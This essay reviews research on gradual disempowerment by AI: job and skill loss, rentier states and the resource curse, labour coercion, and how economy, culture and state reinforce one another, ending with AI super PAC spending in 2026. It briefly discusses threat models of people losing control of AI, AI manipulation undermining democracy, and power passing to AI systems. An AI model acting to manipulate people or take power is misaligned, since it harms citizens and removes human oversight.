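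Sharma and colleagues used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common severe risk, in 0.076 per cent of them. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Users gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

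These rates are rough. Claude's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a mild case that Claude rated moderate still counted as agreement. Single conversations also can't show whether a person's abilities declined over time or whether an employer stopped needing them.

The study matters to this dispute mainly because Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first with teams of humans and AI, and only later with AI alone. If the human members mostly pass on what the AI wrote, the work may stop reflecting human values while people still do it. An official who forwards the software's recommendation unread will not delay an eviction or resign over it. On this view, the protection that institutions get from depending on people could weaken even if the number of jobs stayed the same.

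### How much employers still need people

The measured effect on employment is small so far. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count omits hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which caused most of the gap for young workers. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway but blamed on AI.

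The number of job cuts attributed to AI has not risen steadily either. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, but for only 1,265 in October, the fewest of the year. The Goldman economists estimate that construction jobs connected to data centres have grown by 319,000 more than trend since 2022. AI has so far created more jobs in construction than it has visibly eliminated in offices, but the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished.

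Economists can also estimate AI's effect on jobs without relying on company announcements. In *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (April 2026), Goldman Sachs researchers estimated that AI had slowed job growth by about 16,000 a month over the past year and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. By June, they estimated the slowdown at about 11,000 a month in the industries AI affects.

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent because about 178,000 people left the workforce (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). One economist quoted in the article thinks employers can't add many jobs because most people who want work already have it. Over the year, hourly wages rose by 3 per cent and prices by 3.7 per cent, so pay bought slightly less. None of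 this looks like an economy that has stopped needing people, although a shrinking workforce would hide some of the early signs.

Low layoff figures in good times may also be misleading. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for recessions. If he is right, the count could stay low for years and then rise quickly. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers who have lost jobs to AI take about five weeks longer to find another, and that the new job tends to be exposed to AI as well. Presumably these people can still do their old work, so they have experienced a milder form of the translator's problem.

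Inside companies, the more common change so far is in people's daily work. Armstrong and Shah's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) summarises three years of MIT research based on interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies. The longer paper of the same name (2026) concentrates on more than twenty of them, in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where companies had introduced generative AI, professional and technical staff increasingly oversaw a process they used to carry out themselves. The MIT researchers compare them to airline pilots and power plant operators.

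Supervisors are still needed, but their jobs vary widely. People who supervise nuclear plants and aircraft tend to have interesting, well-paid work, while factory workers who mind automated machines often earn less. The MIT researchers also found companies using AI to predict what their own experts would say, so that staff need not consult them. An expert whose colleagues stop consulting her loses some of her position, even if she keeps her knowledge and salary. The researchers heard only from companies willing to discuss their experiments, which leaves out any that had cut staff and did not want to discuss it. Managers made very different choices with similar tools, so the move into supervision is not inevitable, and neither is whatever might follow it.

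### What would show which loss is ahead

None of these researchers measured skill and economic position in the same people. They could do so by choosing one occupation exposed to AI, such as translation or radiology, and testing a random sample of its workers without AI each year. They could then compare pay and hiring in that occupation with those in similar but less exposed ones. Falling test scores with steady pay and hiring would suggest that enfeeblement was happening faster than disempowerment, while steady scores with falling pay and hiring would suggest the opposite.

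At present, data on pay and hiring is easy to get, but data on skills is not. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this problem the "stock–formation gap". Records of AI use at work cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Controlled experiments can show whether people are learning, but only in small groups.

The researchers would also have to separate beginners from experienced workers, or they would miss anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 people, of whom 25 retire and 25 join each year. If only 12 joined each year, there would still be 870 people after ten years, and their average test score would probably rise because fewer of them would be novices. Their pay might also rise because they were scarcer. Both measures would look healthy until the experienced people retired.

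Rising pay would also be poor reassurance. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the work of Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. The labour share of income should be an earlier warning sign, since it can fall while wages are still rising.

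## Do institutions serve people only because they need them?

A falling labour share is alarming only if people who lose their place in the economy are then treated worse. Kulveit and colleagues think they would be, and their argument depends on this premise more than on any other. They don't say that institutions serve people only because they need them, but they do credit need with "the majority of alignment" between states and citizens. In testable form, the premise is that a state or an economy treats its people worse when it comes to depend on them less.

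"Worse" can mean that a government provides poorer services, such as schools and hospitals, or that it gives people less say in how they are governed. A country could easily do one without the other, and the evidence on the two is quite different.

### War, taxes and rights

The best historical support comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, whose 1990 book on the making of European states Kulveit and colleagues cite. European rulers were often at war and needed money and soldiers from their subjects. A ruler could try to seize both, but that provoked revolts and required many collectors. Bargaining was often easier, so even an ungenerous ruler had reason to do it. Subjects paid and fought, and in return they won assemblies with a say over taxes, courts that protected their property, and much later schools, pensions and votes.

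Kulveit and colleagues extend the reasoning to modern states. A government that competes with others needs skilled workers, and one that relies on a mass army needs soldiers willing to fight. They add that some autocracies invested in education and the rule of law for such reasons, and that in South Korea and Taiwan this helped bring about democracy two generations later.

The end of conscription in several countries suggests that rights can outlast the particular need that produced them. If the need for soldiers helped people win the vote, the end of mass armies should have put the vote at some risk. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, France released its last conscripts in 2001, and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. None of them took the vote away from anyone as a result. Their governments still needed workers and taxpayers, however, so these cases only show what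 happened when governments lost one kind of dependence on people and kept others.

### Governments that live on oil

Oil states are the closest thing to an experiment in which a government stops needing its people's money. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), trace the idea to Hossein Mahdavy, who observed in 1970 that a government with large payments from abroad could grow without taxing its citizens. It could then ignore, bribe or coerce them. Later writers reversed the American colonists' slogan to "no representation without taxation".

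Such a country is usually called a rentier state. Rent here means income from owning something valuable, such as an oilfield, rather than from work. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) set four conditions: rent dominates the economy, it comes from abroad, only a few people take part in generating it, and the government receives most of it. In the Arab oil states of the time, oil supplied more than 90 per cent of government revenue and employed 2 or 3 per cent of the workforce.

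Beblawi's account supports the premise on political say and contradicts it on nearly everything else. He wrote that citizens who pay almost no taxes are "far less demanding in terms of political participation". But their governments were also lavish. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began buying land from prominent families at prices that had little to do with its market value, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates later did the same. Education and health care were free or nearly free, and usually adequate and sometimes excellent. Most citizens who wanted a government job could get one, and many officials saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours. Beblawi describes these benefits as the ruler's benevolence, which can make citizens very comfortable but leaves them with little to bargain with if the benefits stop.

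His second condition complicates the comparison with AI. Beblawi thought rent from inside a country could not sustain a rentier state, because people at home would have to produce the wealth and the government would need them. Machines might remove that obstacle, since an AI company could earn enormous profits with hardly any staff. But its owners, unlike a foreign buyer of oil, might well live in the country and would have plenty of influence over the government. A government that lived on AI profits might therefore depend heavily on those few owners while not needing its other citizens.

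### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays Drago and Laine published in April 2025, centres on the comparison with oil. Countries rich in natural resources often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with mixed economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". Drago and Laine expect AI that can replace human labour to have the same effect on every country that adopts it.

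Drago and Laine say that powerful actors, meaning states, companies and other large organisations, look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money as taxpayers or workers, and they can threaten the position of the powerful by voting or revolting. Suppose a year of schooling costs the state 10,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by 50,000, of which the state takes 30 per cent in tax. The state gets back 15,000, so the schooling pays for itself even if no official cares about children. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to 10,000, the state gets back only 3,000. Drago and Laine concede that parents may still want a human teacher, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to pay for one.

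Drago and Laine also argue that technology has previously changed which people mattered. Bronze was effective but scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors had the good weapons and ruled. Iron could arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry then replaced the chariots, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. They take this example from the work of McInnes and colleagues on how competition between states shapes societies.

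Much of this is close to what Kulveit and colleagues had written three months earlier. Drago and Laine link to their paper, and David Duvenaud, one of its co-authors, reviewed drafts of the essays. The two accounts differ mainly on who ends up with power. Drago and Laine expect the gains to go to powerful actors who are "likely human-controlled (at least for a while)". In their best case, the world resembles a richer and more unequal Norway without social mobility. In a worse one, whoever held capital when AI arrived founds a permanent aristocracy. Kulveit and colleagues criticize the debate for concentrating on small groups of people gaining power, and want readers to consider that power might pass to the AI systems themselves. In that case, even an heir with a large stake in an AI company could end up with as little control as everyone else.

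The essays also have no real counterpart to the paper's argument about culture, and are more hopeful about remedies. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan, whereas Drago and Laine propose protecting the world against AI catastrophes without centralising control, spreading AI that makes people more productive, and strengthening democratic institutions.

Drago and Laine's version is easier to test against real countries because it keeps people in charge. They suggest that the curse is taking hold when a government's sources of revenue start to look like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of Congo. By their own figures, this is a poor signal. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway, and mining about a third in Congo, yet Norway ranks second in the world on the United Nations' index of human development, while an estimated 73.5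 per cent of Congolese lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

### Whether oil keeps dictators in power

Political scientists have argued for more than twenty years about whether oil makes governments less democratic. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 (least democratic) to 10, and measured its reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a share of national output. He allowed for average income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the country's own score five years earlier. Where fuel exports were about 45 per cent of output, as in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, oil alone lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points.

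Ross also found that exports of other minerals lowered the score, while exports of food and other crops did not. This contrast is better evidence for the premise than the main result. Farming needs many workers and brings little rent to the government, so a country can export a lot of coffee and still depend on its people. The effect of oil was also smaller in richer countries. By his estimate, an oil find worth $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if average income was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

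Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparisons between countries miss lasting differences among them. Suppose a country without oil scores 8 for democracy, and a desert monarchy scores 1 both before and after it discovers oil. Comparing the two makes oil look very harmful, but comparing the monarchy with its own past shows no effect. Haber and Menaldo gathered data going back to 1800 and used country fixed effects, a method that compares each country with its own past. They found no resource curse. Ross had reported in a footnote to his 2001 article that oil was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects.

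Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's own data. They agreed that oil had no clear effect on democracy before the 1970s, but found a strong one from about 1980. Until the 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. During the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 worth per person. With the threshold at $500, the rate was five times as high.

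Andersen and Ross also criticised Haber and Menaldo for judging 45 of 53 resource-reliant states unharmed because most had become more democratic over time. In the example above, the monarchy's score stayed at 1, but if similar monarchies without oil rose from 1 to 5 in the same years, oil may have kept its score 4 points lower. That criticism seems right, and the strongest part of their reply is the date of the change. Oil came to matter when governments no longer needed to raise as much money from anyone else, as the premise predicts. But much else happened around 1980, including a jump in oil prices.

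Smith and Waldner accept that a large literature supports the political resource curse, but think the curse is mostly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They argue that the small principalities on its eastern shore bias the results, because some of them would presumably not exist as separate states without oil, so the data contain no similar states without oil for comparison. Once they correct for this, they find no evidence of a curse, and they think oil may even have helped some new democracies last. Latin American oil producers, for example, have become democratic since the early 1980s.

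The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because hardly anyone in this debate claims that oil regularly destroys established democracies. Ross's version of the claim, in the later review *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), is that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable. Drago and Laine themselves cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. For people who now have the vote, the oil evidence is therefore less worrying than the phrase "resource curse" suggests, though it is considerably more worrying for people who don't.

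### Why Oman built schools

A government's democracy score is a poor guide to the quality of its health care. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two oil states whose rulers took power in the 1970s, when both countries were very poor. Between 1995 and 2014, each received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to only 109, while a small circle around the president kept the money. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which restates the premise of Kulveit and colleagues, lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. The mortality figures make that very hard to believe.

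Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them, and they used welfare to draw support away from it. Across oil-rich states, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the 15 years after such a threat appeared than in states without one, although the results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist rebels had no such effect, because better schools elsewhere would not have satisfied them.

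Eibl and Hertog would expect oil rulers who face no threat to keep the money, as the premise also predicts. But Omanis got their clinics because they posed a threat, even though their taxes hardly mattered. Stretching the word "need" to include every ruler's need to avoid revolt would make the premise almost impossible to refute, since any kindness could count as evidence of a hidden need. It seems better to say that people have two kinds of leverage, usefulness and the ability to cause trouble, and that either can be enough.

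Drago and Laine reply that rulers who gave way to a threat could go back to repression, and that AI would help them spot and crush the next threat. Eibl and Hertog give a reason to doubt that rulers would go back so easily, since cutting an existing welfare programme gives opponents something to rally around. But this protection depends on opponents being able to rally, so better surveillance would weaken it too.

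Norway's government treats its people very well, and no rebellion forced it to. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that the country already had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and a critical press when it found oil. They regard its path as narrow and hard to copy. Norway is also only a partial test, because its government gets more than two-thirds of its income from sources other than oil and still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, build and fight. It is much weaker evidence about how a government would treat people if it could get all its income from machines.

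### Workers whom masters needed

Being needed does not guarantee good treatment, since masters depended on slaves and serfs and still treated them badly. In the United States, the cotton gin of 1793 made raw cotton much faster to clean, so planters wanted far more people to grow and pick it. The enslaved population rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. The greater need for their labor made slavery more profitable and more entrenched.

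Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky gave a formal explanation in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). In their model, an employer can spend money on force as well as on wages. Employers use more force when demand for labour is higher, because they gain more from extracting effort, and less when workers have better alternatives.

In a simpler invented example, a labourer could earn 6 a year in a nearby town, so a landowner who wants to keep him must either pay him 6 or stop him from leaving. Guards cost 2 and food costs 3, so force is cheaper at 5. If new roads make escape easier and guards cost 4, force costs 7 and the landowner pays the wage. The landowner needs the labourer just as much as before, and the only change is that the labourer can escape more easily.

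Scarce labour can strengthen or weaken workers' position. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, English landlords had Parliament cap wages, but labourers could often leave for a better employer, and serfdom gradually died out. In much of eastern Europe, landlords in later centuries responded to a shortage of workers by tying peasants more tightly to the land.

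Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that markets have supported trades we now find repugnant, and that human trafficking continues today. They point out that even the worst regimes had to meet basic needs, but that is a very low minimum. A planter had to keep most of his workers alive and could otherwise be almost as cruel as he liked.

People were protected, then, by being able to withhold something that others wanted, and how well they could do this depended on the kind of work. A guard can see whether someone is picking cotton, but he can't easily force an engineer to have a good idea. Drago and Laine come near to this point when they cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that nearly all farming societies were rigid hierarchies and that industrial ones had reasons to want educated and fairly free citizens. Farming rulers depended completely on peasants, but they could extract farm work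 by force more easily than industrial states could extract the work they needed.

This correction weakens the premise as a description of history but does little to change its conclusion, because workers whom nobody needs cannot bargain by withholding their labour. AI could in principle end forced labour, since a landowner with machines has no use for slaves, but that would not ensure that the people it freed had anything to live on.

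### People who don't work but still get support

Rich countries spend roughly 8 per cent of their output on public pensions, although most recipients will never work again. Few people propose abandoning them because they are no longer useful, so in this case, at least, institutions don't seem to serve people only because they need them.

A defender of the premise can say that pensioners benefit from other people's usefulness. Pensioners paid taxes earlier, today's workers expect to grow old, and many workers would otherwise have to support their parents themselves. All these reasons involve workers who have influence. Drago and Laine also point out that payroll taxes fund Social Security, the American state pension, so automation would reduce its funding. They report that the programme is expected to run short in 2033 even without AI.

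People with severe lifelong disabilities are a harder case for the premise. Many will never pay much tax, and some cannot vote or protest. They still receive care, sometimes at great cost, because other people think it would be monstrous to withhold it. Families and campaigners have had to fight for this care, and before the twentieth century most states provided far less. Still, it shows that a society can care for people from whom it expects nothing, provided that the people who want them cared for have some power.

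The cost of generosity also matters. *AI and the Economy* (2026) takes a hopeful view, in which AI enlarges the economy and governments collect more tax without raising rates, then spend it on better public services. Suppose a government spends 8 per cent of economic output on pensions. If output rises tenfold, the same pensions take 0.8 per cent, and doubling them would take 1.6 per cent. A government with only a weak motive might still pay that. Eibl and Hertog make a similar point about oil money, which lets a frightened ruler pay for both soldiers and schools.

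The calculation assumes that prices don't change, but an economy full of data centres might bid up the price of land and energy. It also shows only that a government could afford to treat its people well, not that it would. Equatorial Guinea's government could afford to do so but hasn't.

### Votes, laws and the people who enforce them

Another objection is that legal rights never depended on usefulness. A retired bus driver's vote counts as much as an engineer's, and a court will protect the home of somebody who hasn't worked for years. If machines did every job, people without wages would be an overwhelming majority and could vote to tax the owners of the machines.

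Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes and court rulings depend on people to carry them out. Clerks count the ballots, officials implement the new law, and police officers and soldiers deal with anyone who resists. A president who ignores an election needs most of these people to go along, and Hendrycks and colleagues feared that a tyrant with AI could escape this check. If software did all these jobs, citizens would still have a vote, but whether it counted would depend on whoever gave the software its instructions.

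Automated enforcement need not favour tyrants. Drago and Laine point out that fewer people would have to agree to a coup, but that builders could code limits into an AI army that soldiers' customs cannot guarantee. They leave open which effect is larger. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and predicts that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because such states control people by threatening them, and nobody can frighten an AI system into confessing or obeying. These states would also face more citizens who were unemployed and angry.

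This prediction is some comfort to people who worry about immortal dictatorships, but not much to ordinary citizens, because an AI police force that the president can't control is unlikely to obey voters either. The prediction also concerns AI with a good deal of independence, and a government might prefer less capable systems that do as they are told.

The reply about replaceable enforcers is sound, but it applies only after they have been replaced. Until then, people still have both their votes and most of their economic leverage, and can use them to decide how a state may automate its police and who can change the automated system's instructions. Norway had its institutions in place before the oil money came, whereas countries that wait until most of their revenue comes from AI would be more like the Gulf states, where the money came first.

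### How far the premise holds, and who stated it first

The evidence favours a more modest version of the premise than the 2025 paper's. When a government stops needing its people's money, people without political rights find them harder to win, but people who already have them tend to keep them. Material treatment varies enormously and depends a good deal on who can make trouble for the government. All of this evidence comes from places where people remained useful in other ways. Kuwait hired foreigners to do much of its work, and Equatorial Guinea's president still needs guards. No country has ever been able to do without people altogether, so the claim that people would lose all their leverage, rather than some of it, is an extrapolation. It is a reasonable one, since people's usefulness and their capacity for revolt would shrink together.

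Mahdavy, Beblawi and Tilly had all stated the premise for the state long before 2025, without reference to AI. Critch and Krueger applied it to AI and the economy in 2020, in their discussion of lost trade leverage, and Critch and Russell illustrated it three years later with their production web story. The link between AI and the state's need for its citizens had also been published just before the 2025 paper. In late December 2024, Laine wrote that since the industrial revolution "the interests of states and people have been unusually aligned", because a strong state needs efficient markets and good schools. Drago quoted this in an earlier post, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, to explain why states care about their people.

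Kulveit and colleagues cite Tilly and Beblawi for the idea that governments serve people because they need them, and don't present it as their own. The evidence is uneven for their wider claim that economies and cultures depend on people in the same way. Oil-rich states provide a test for governments and slavery provides one for employers, but nobody has found a comparable test for culture.

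## Do the economy, culture and the state correct one another or drag one another down?

When people lose ground in one part of society, they can sometimes recover it through another. Most British mill workers of the 1830s could not vote and had little power over their employers, but campaigners won enough support from the public and Parliament to limit children's working hours in 1833 and those of women and teenagers in 1847. If this still works, people would have to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state separately before they were disempowered. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it will keep working, because the connections that let one system correct another can also spread damage between them, an effect they call mutual reinforcement.

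### What the 2023 overview connected

The idea that AI risks feed on one another was in print by 2023. Hendrycks and colleagues close their overview with three examples:

- Companies racing to develop AI save money on information security, and one of their systems leaks. Someone who wants to do harm gets hold of it.
- A research team under competitive pressure, in a company with a weak safety culture, mistakes general improvements in ability for progress on safety. Models become more capable sooner, which leaves less time to learn to control them and makes rivals hurry too. Eventually a company releases a powerful system that people lose control of.
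- Military competition makes AI weapons more powerful and more autonomous. If people then lost control of AI, the weapons would make the loss deadlier, and perhaps fatal to humanity.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that sources of risk can "combine, trigger, and reinforce one another". The research team example is a feedback loop, because faster development adds to the competitive pressure that caused it.

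But these chains connect causes of accidents, attacks and loss of control, namely a race, a careless organisation, a criminal and a machine that people can't restrain. None of the three describes a change in the economy that alters the state, or a change in culture that alters the economy. A company whose AI stayed secure and did exactly what its managers asked would not appear in any of them, even if the company had replaced all its staff and was lobbying for a law to help others do the same.

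Hendrycks and colleagues then list existing problems that AI could make much worse, including inequality of power, disinformation and rapid automation. They add that AI manipulation could undermine democracy and so make an irreversible totalitarian regime more likely. This link from culture to the state would fit into the 2025 paper, but it takes up one sentence, and they don't ask what such a state would do to culture or the economy in return. They use it to argue that people who worry about extinction should not ignore everyday harms, and should support broad social measures as well as technical research on controlling AI.

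### Six links that work in either direction

Kulveit and colleagues begin with an objection to their own argument. People usually think of the economy, culture and the state as checks on one another, so one might expect a healthy system to correct a failing one. In an appendix, they describe how each of the three affects the other two. The table lists these six links, with everyday examples of each helping and harming people.

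| Link | How the influence travels | Helping people | Harming people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economy to culture** | Advertising, sponsorship, ownership of media | A publisher pays for investigative reporting | Cigarette advertising |
| **Economy to state** | Lobbying, donations, politicians' concern for local employers | Exporters lobby against a war | Mine owners lobby against safety rules |
| **State to economy** | Laws, taxes, enforceable contracts | A ban on child labour | Seizure of farms |
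| **State to culture** | Schools, censorship, public funding | Teaching every child to read | Closing newspapers |
| **Culture to state** | Voting, protest, the beliefs of politicians | The campaign to abolish slavery | Prejudice that wins votes for segregation |
| **Culture to economy** | What people buy and which careers they respect | A stigma that keeps talent out of a harmful industry | A boycott of a minority's shops |

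*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the links between the economy, culture and the state are neutral towards human values, so they can transmit bad influence as easily as good. It also argues that using one system to correct another can shift the burden to the correcting system and leave people dependent on it. Finally, it argues that the same incentives push all three systems towards relying less on people.

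The links between the economy, culture and the state can do good as well as harm, so their existence alone does not imply that things will get worse. The pessimistic conclusion needs a reason why people will use them more for harm, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that incentives provide one. A company that profits by replacing its staff also profits from a law that permits this and a public that approves of it, and its profits pay for the lobbying and advertising. The staff it replaced have an equally strong reason to push the other way, but less means to do so, because they have lost their wages and their ability to strike. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems might be better than people at finding opportunities to use the links in this way.

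The claim about common incentives is different, since it would hold even if no system affected any other. Companies that build AI resist regulation to protect future profits, states compete with one another in AI research, and some people who have close relationships with chatbots want to reduce the stigma. Limiting the influence of one system on another helps only when the harm spreads between them. Strict limits on campaign donations, for example, would reduce the economy's influence on the state, but they would not stop a government from automating its own offices to save money.

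### How a remedy can create a new dependence

Kulveit and colleagues explain "shifting the burden" with the example of mass unemployment caused by AI, where the obvious answer is to tax the companies that profit and give the money to everyone else.

In an invented country, a typical household earns 100 a year, pays 30 in tax and lives on the other 70. A government that mistreats such households risks losing part of that 30, because they can strike, emigrate or hide their income. Then machines take over the work and wages disappear. The government taxes the AI companies and pays each household 80 a year. Each household has 10 more to live on than before, but the government no longer risks losing tax from households it mistreats, and it can threaten to withhold their 80. In the words of Kulveit and colleagues, the state has "gained economic leverage over humans".

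Alaska is a small real example. It has no state income tax, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend, leaving roughly $1,000, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Voters were furious, and two years later they elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount, but legislators have usually paid less than the old formula required. Alaskans could vote, and most also had wages, so they lost a useful sum but not their livelihood. A similar cut would do much more harm to people who lived entirely on such a payment.

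Part of the danger is that people would have only one system left to rely on. Suppose that in each generation there is a 10 per cent chance that wages fail to support most people, and an independent 10 per cent chance that the state fails to. The chance that both fail in the same generation is then 1 per cent. Once wages have permanently stopped supporting most people, the chance that they are left with nothing rises to 10 per cent. If the same incentives weaken both wages and the state, the chance of both failing was higher than 1 per cent from the start.

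Kulveit and colleagues see the same pattern elsewhere. A government could regulate manipulative chatbots and AI-generated propaganda, but it would then have more power over what citizens see and think, including about the government itself. Citizens could take more direct control of the state, for example by voting on individual laws. The state would then be more exposed to whatever was shaping their opinions.

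This is a good argument against relying on one remedy, but a poor argument against redistribution. Without the payment, households in the example would have no income and still no leverage over the government. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose progressive taxes on AI revenue. Their argument bears on the form that redistribution takes. Giving each household shares in the AI companies would make it harder for an official to cut off one critic's income, although courts would still have to protect the shares. Ownership may not preserve influence for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

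### Why the strength of the links matters

Mutual reinforcement could turn a manageable problem into a catastrophe, depending on how much of the loss in one system spreads to the others. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose people start with 100 points of influence over each of the three systems, and AI directly removes *d* points from each. Each system then passes a share *k* of its total loss to each of the other two. A system's total loss, *L*, is its direct loss plus what it receives from the other two:

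L = d + 2kL, which gives L = d / (1 − 2k)

With a direct loss of 5 points, the results are as follows.

| Share passed on (*k*) | What it means | Total loss in each system |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | The systems partly correct one another | About 3.6 |
| 0 | The systems don't affect one another | 5 |
| 0.1 | Weak reinforcement | 6.25 |
| 0.4 | Strong reinforcement | 25 |
| 0.5 | Each round of losses causes another just as large | No limit |

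When *k* is 0.4, each system first loses 5 points, then 4 more because of the losses in the other two, then 3.2, then 2.56, and so on, and its total loss approaches 25. When *k* is 0.5, each system loses another 5 points every round, and after 20 rounds people have no influence left. Small increases in *k* matter much more near 0.5. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.45 increases the total loss from 25 to 50 points, whereas raising it from 0 to 0.05 adds only about half a point.

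Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect *k* to be positive by default, but do not estimate its size. They call for early warning indicators of feedback loops, and list as an open research question the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. So their argument doesn't show whether *k* is closer to 0.1, where mutual reinforcement hardly matters, or to 0.5, where it would be decisive.

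Some links can also spread damage while others correct it. Suppose there are only two systems, the economy and the state, and each has a direct loss of 5 points. The economy also loses 0.4 of whatever the state loses, because a weaker state regulates badly, while the state recovers 0.3 of whatever the economy loses, because people who lose their jobs turn out to vote. The economy ends up losing 6.25 points and the state only about 3.1. If both links had spread damage at 0.4, each system would have lost about 8.3. A correcting link can therefore limit the losses even when the other link spreads damage, so it matters a good deal whether voters actually respond this way.

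### Tobacco and oil

Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for several decades used money to influence both government policy and public attitudes. Strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer appeared in the early 1950s. American cigarette companies responded by setting up a research body that helped sustain doubt about the link, and they kept advertising heavily.

The correction came eventually. Congress required a warning on cigarette packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, and about 11 per cent do now. The same links that had protected the industry were by then working against it. But the settlement came more than 40 years after the evidence, and the people who forced the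 change were doctors, lawyers, jurors and voters whom the country could not do without.

The settlement also gave states that wanted people to stop smoking a financial interest in continued smoking, because the yearly payments rise and fall with cigarette sales and several states had borrowed against them. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond to appeal a verdict. Many state attorneys general, whose offices had sued the industry a few years earlier, asked for a smaller bond because a bankrupt company could not make its payments.

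The oil industry, which Critch and Russell used as a model for an unchecked AI industry, shows how hard it is to measure the effect of lobbying. In the 1990s an alliance that included oil companies campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding limits on greenhouse gases, and the United States never ratified it. But the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty that exempted developing countries, a result that lobbying probably can't fully explain. One of the resolution's main sponsors, Robert Byrd, represented the coal state of West Virginia. Kulveit and colleagues mention that politicians protect an industry when their constituents' prosperity depends on it, even if nobody buys their support. If the economy ran mainly on AI, every politician would have that reason to protect the AI industry.

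### AI money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry has now openly tried to use its wealth to influence the state. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network planned to support AI-friendly politicians of both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back.

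Other groups soon spent money on the opposite side. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, uses a different tracker and reports $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from its opponents. The main groups did as follows.

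| Groups | What they want | Who pays | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Lost all three competitive races it entered and won mainly in safe seats |
| **Public First** | Binding safety rules for the leading AI companies | Largely Anthropic | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
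| **Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together** | To make AI industry money a liability for candidates | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

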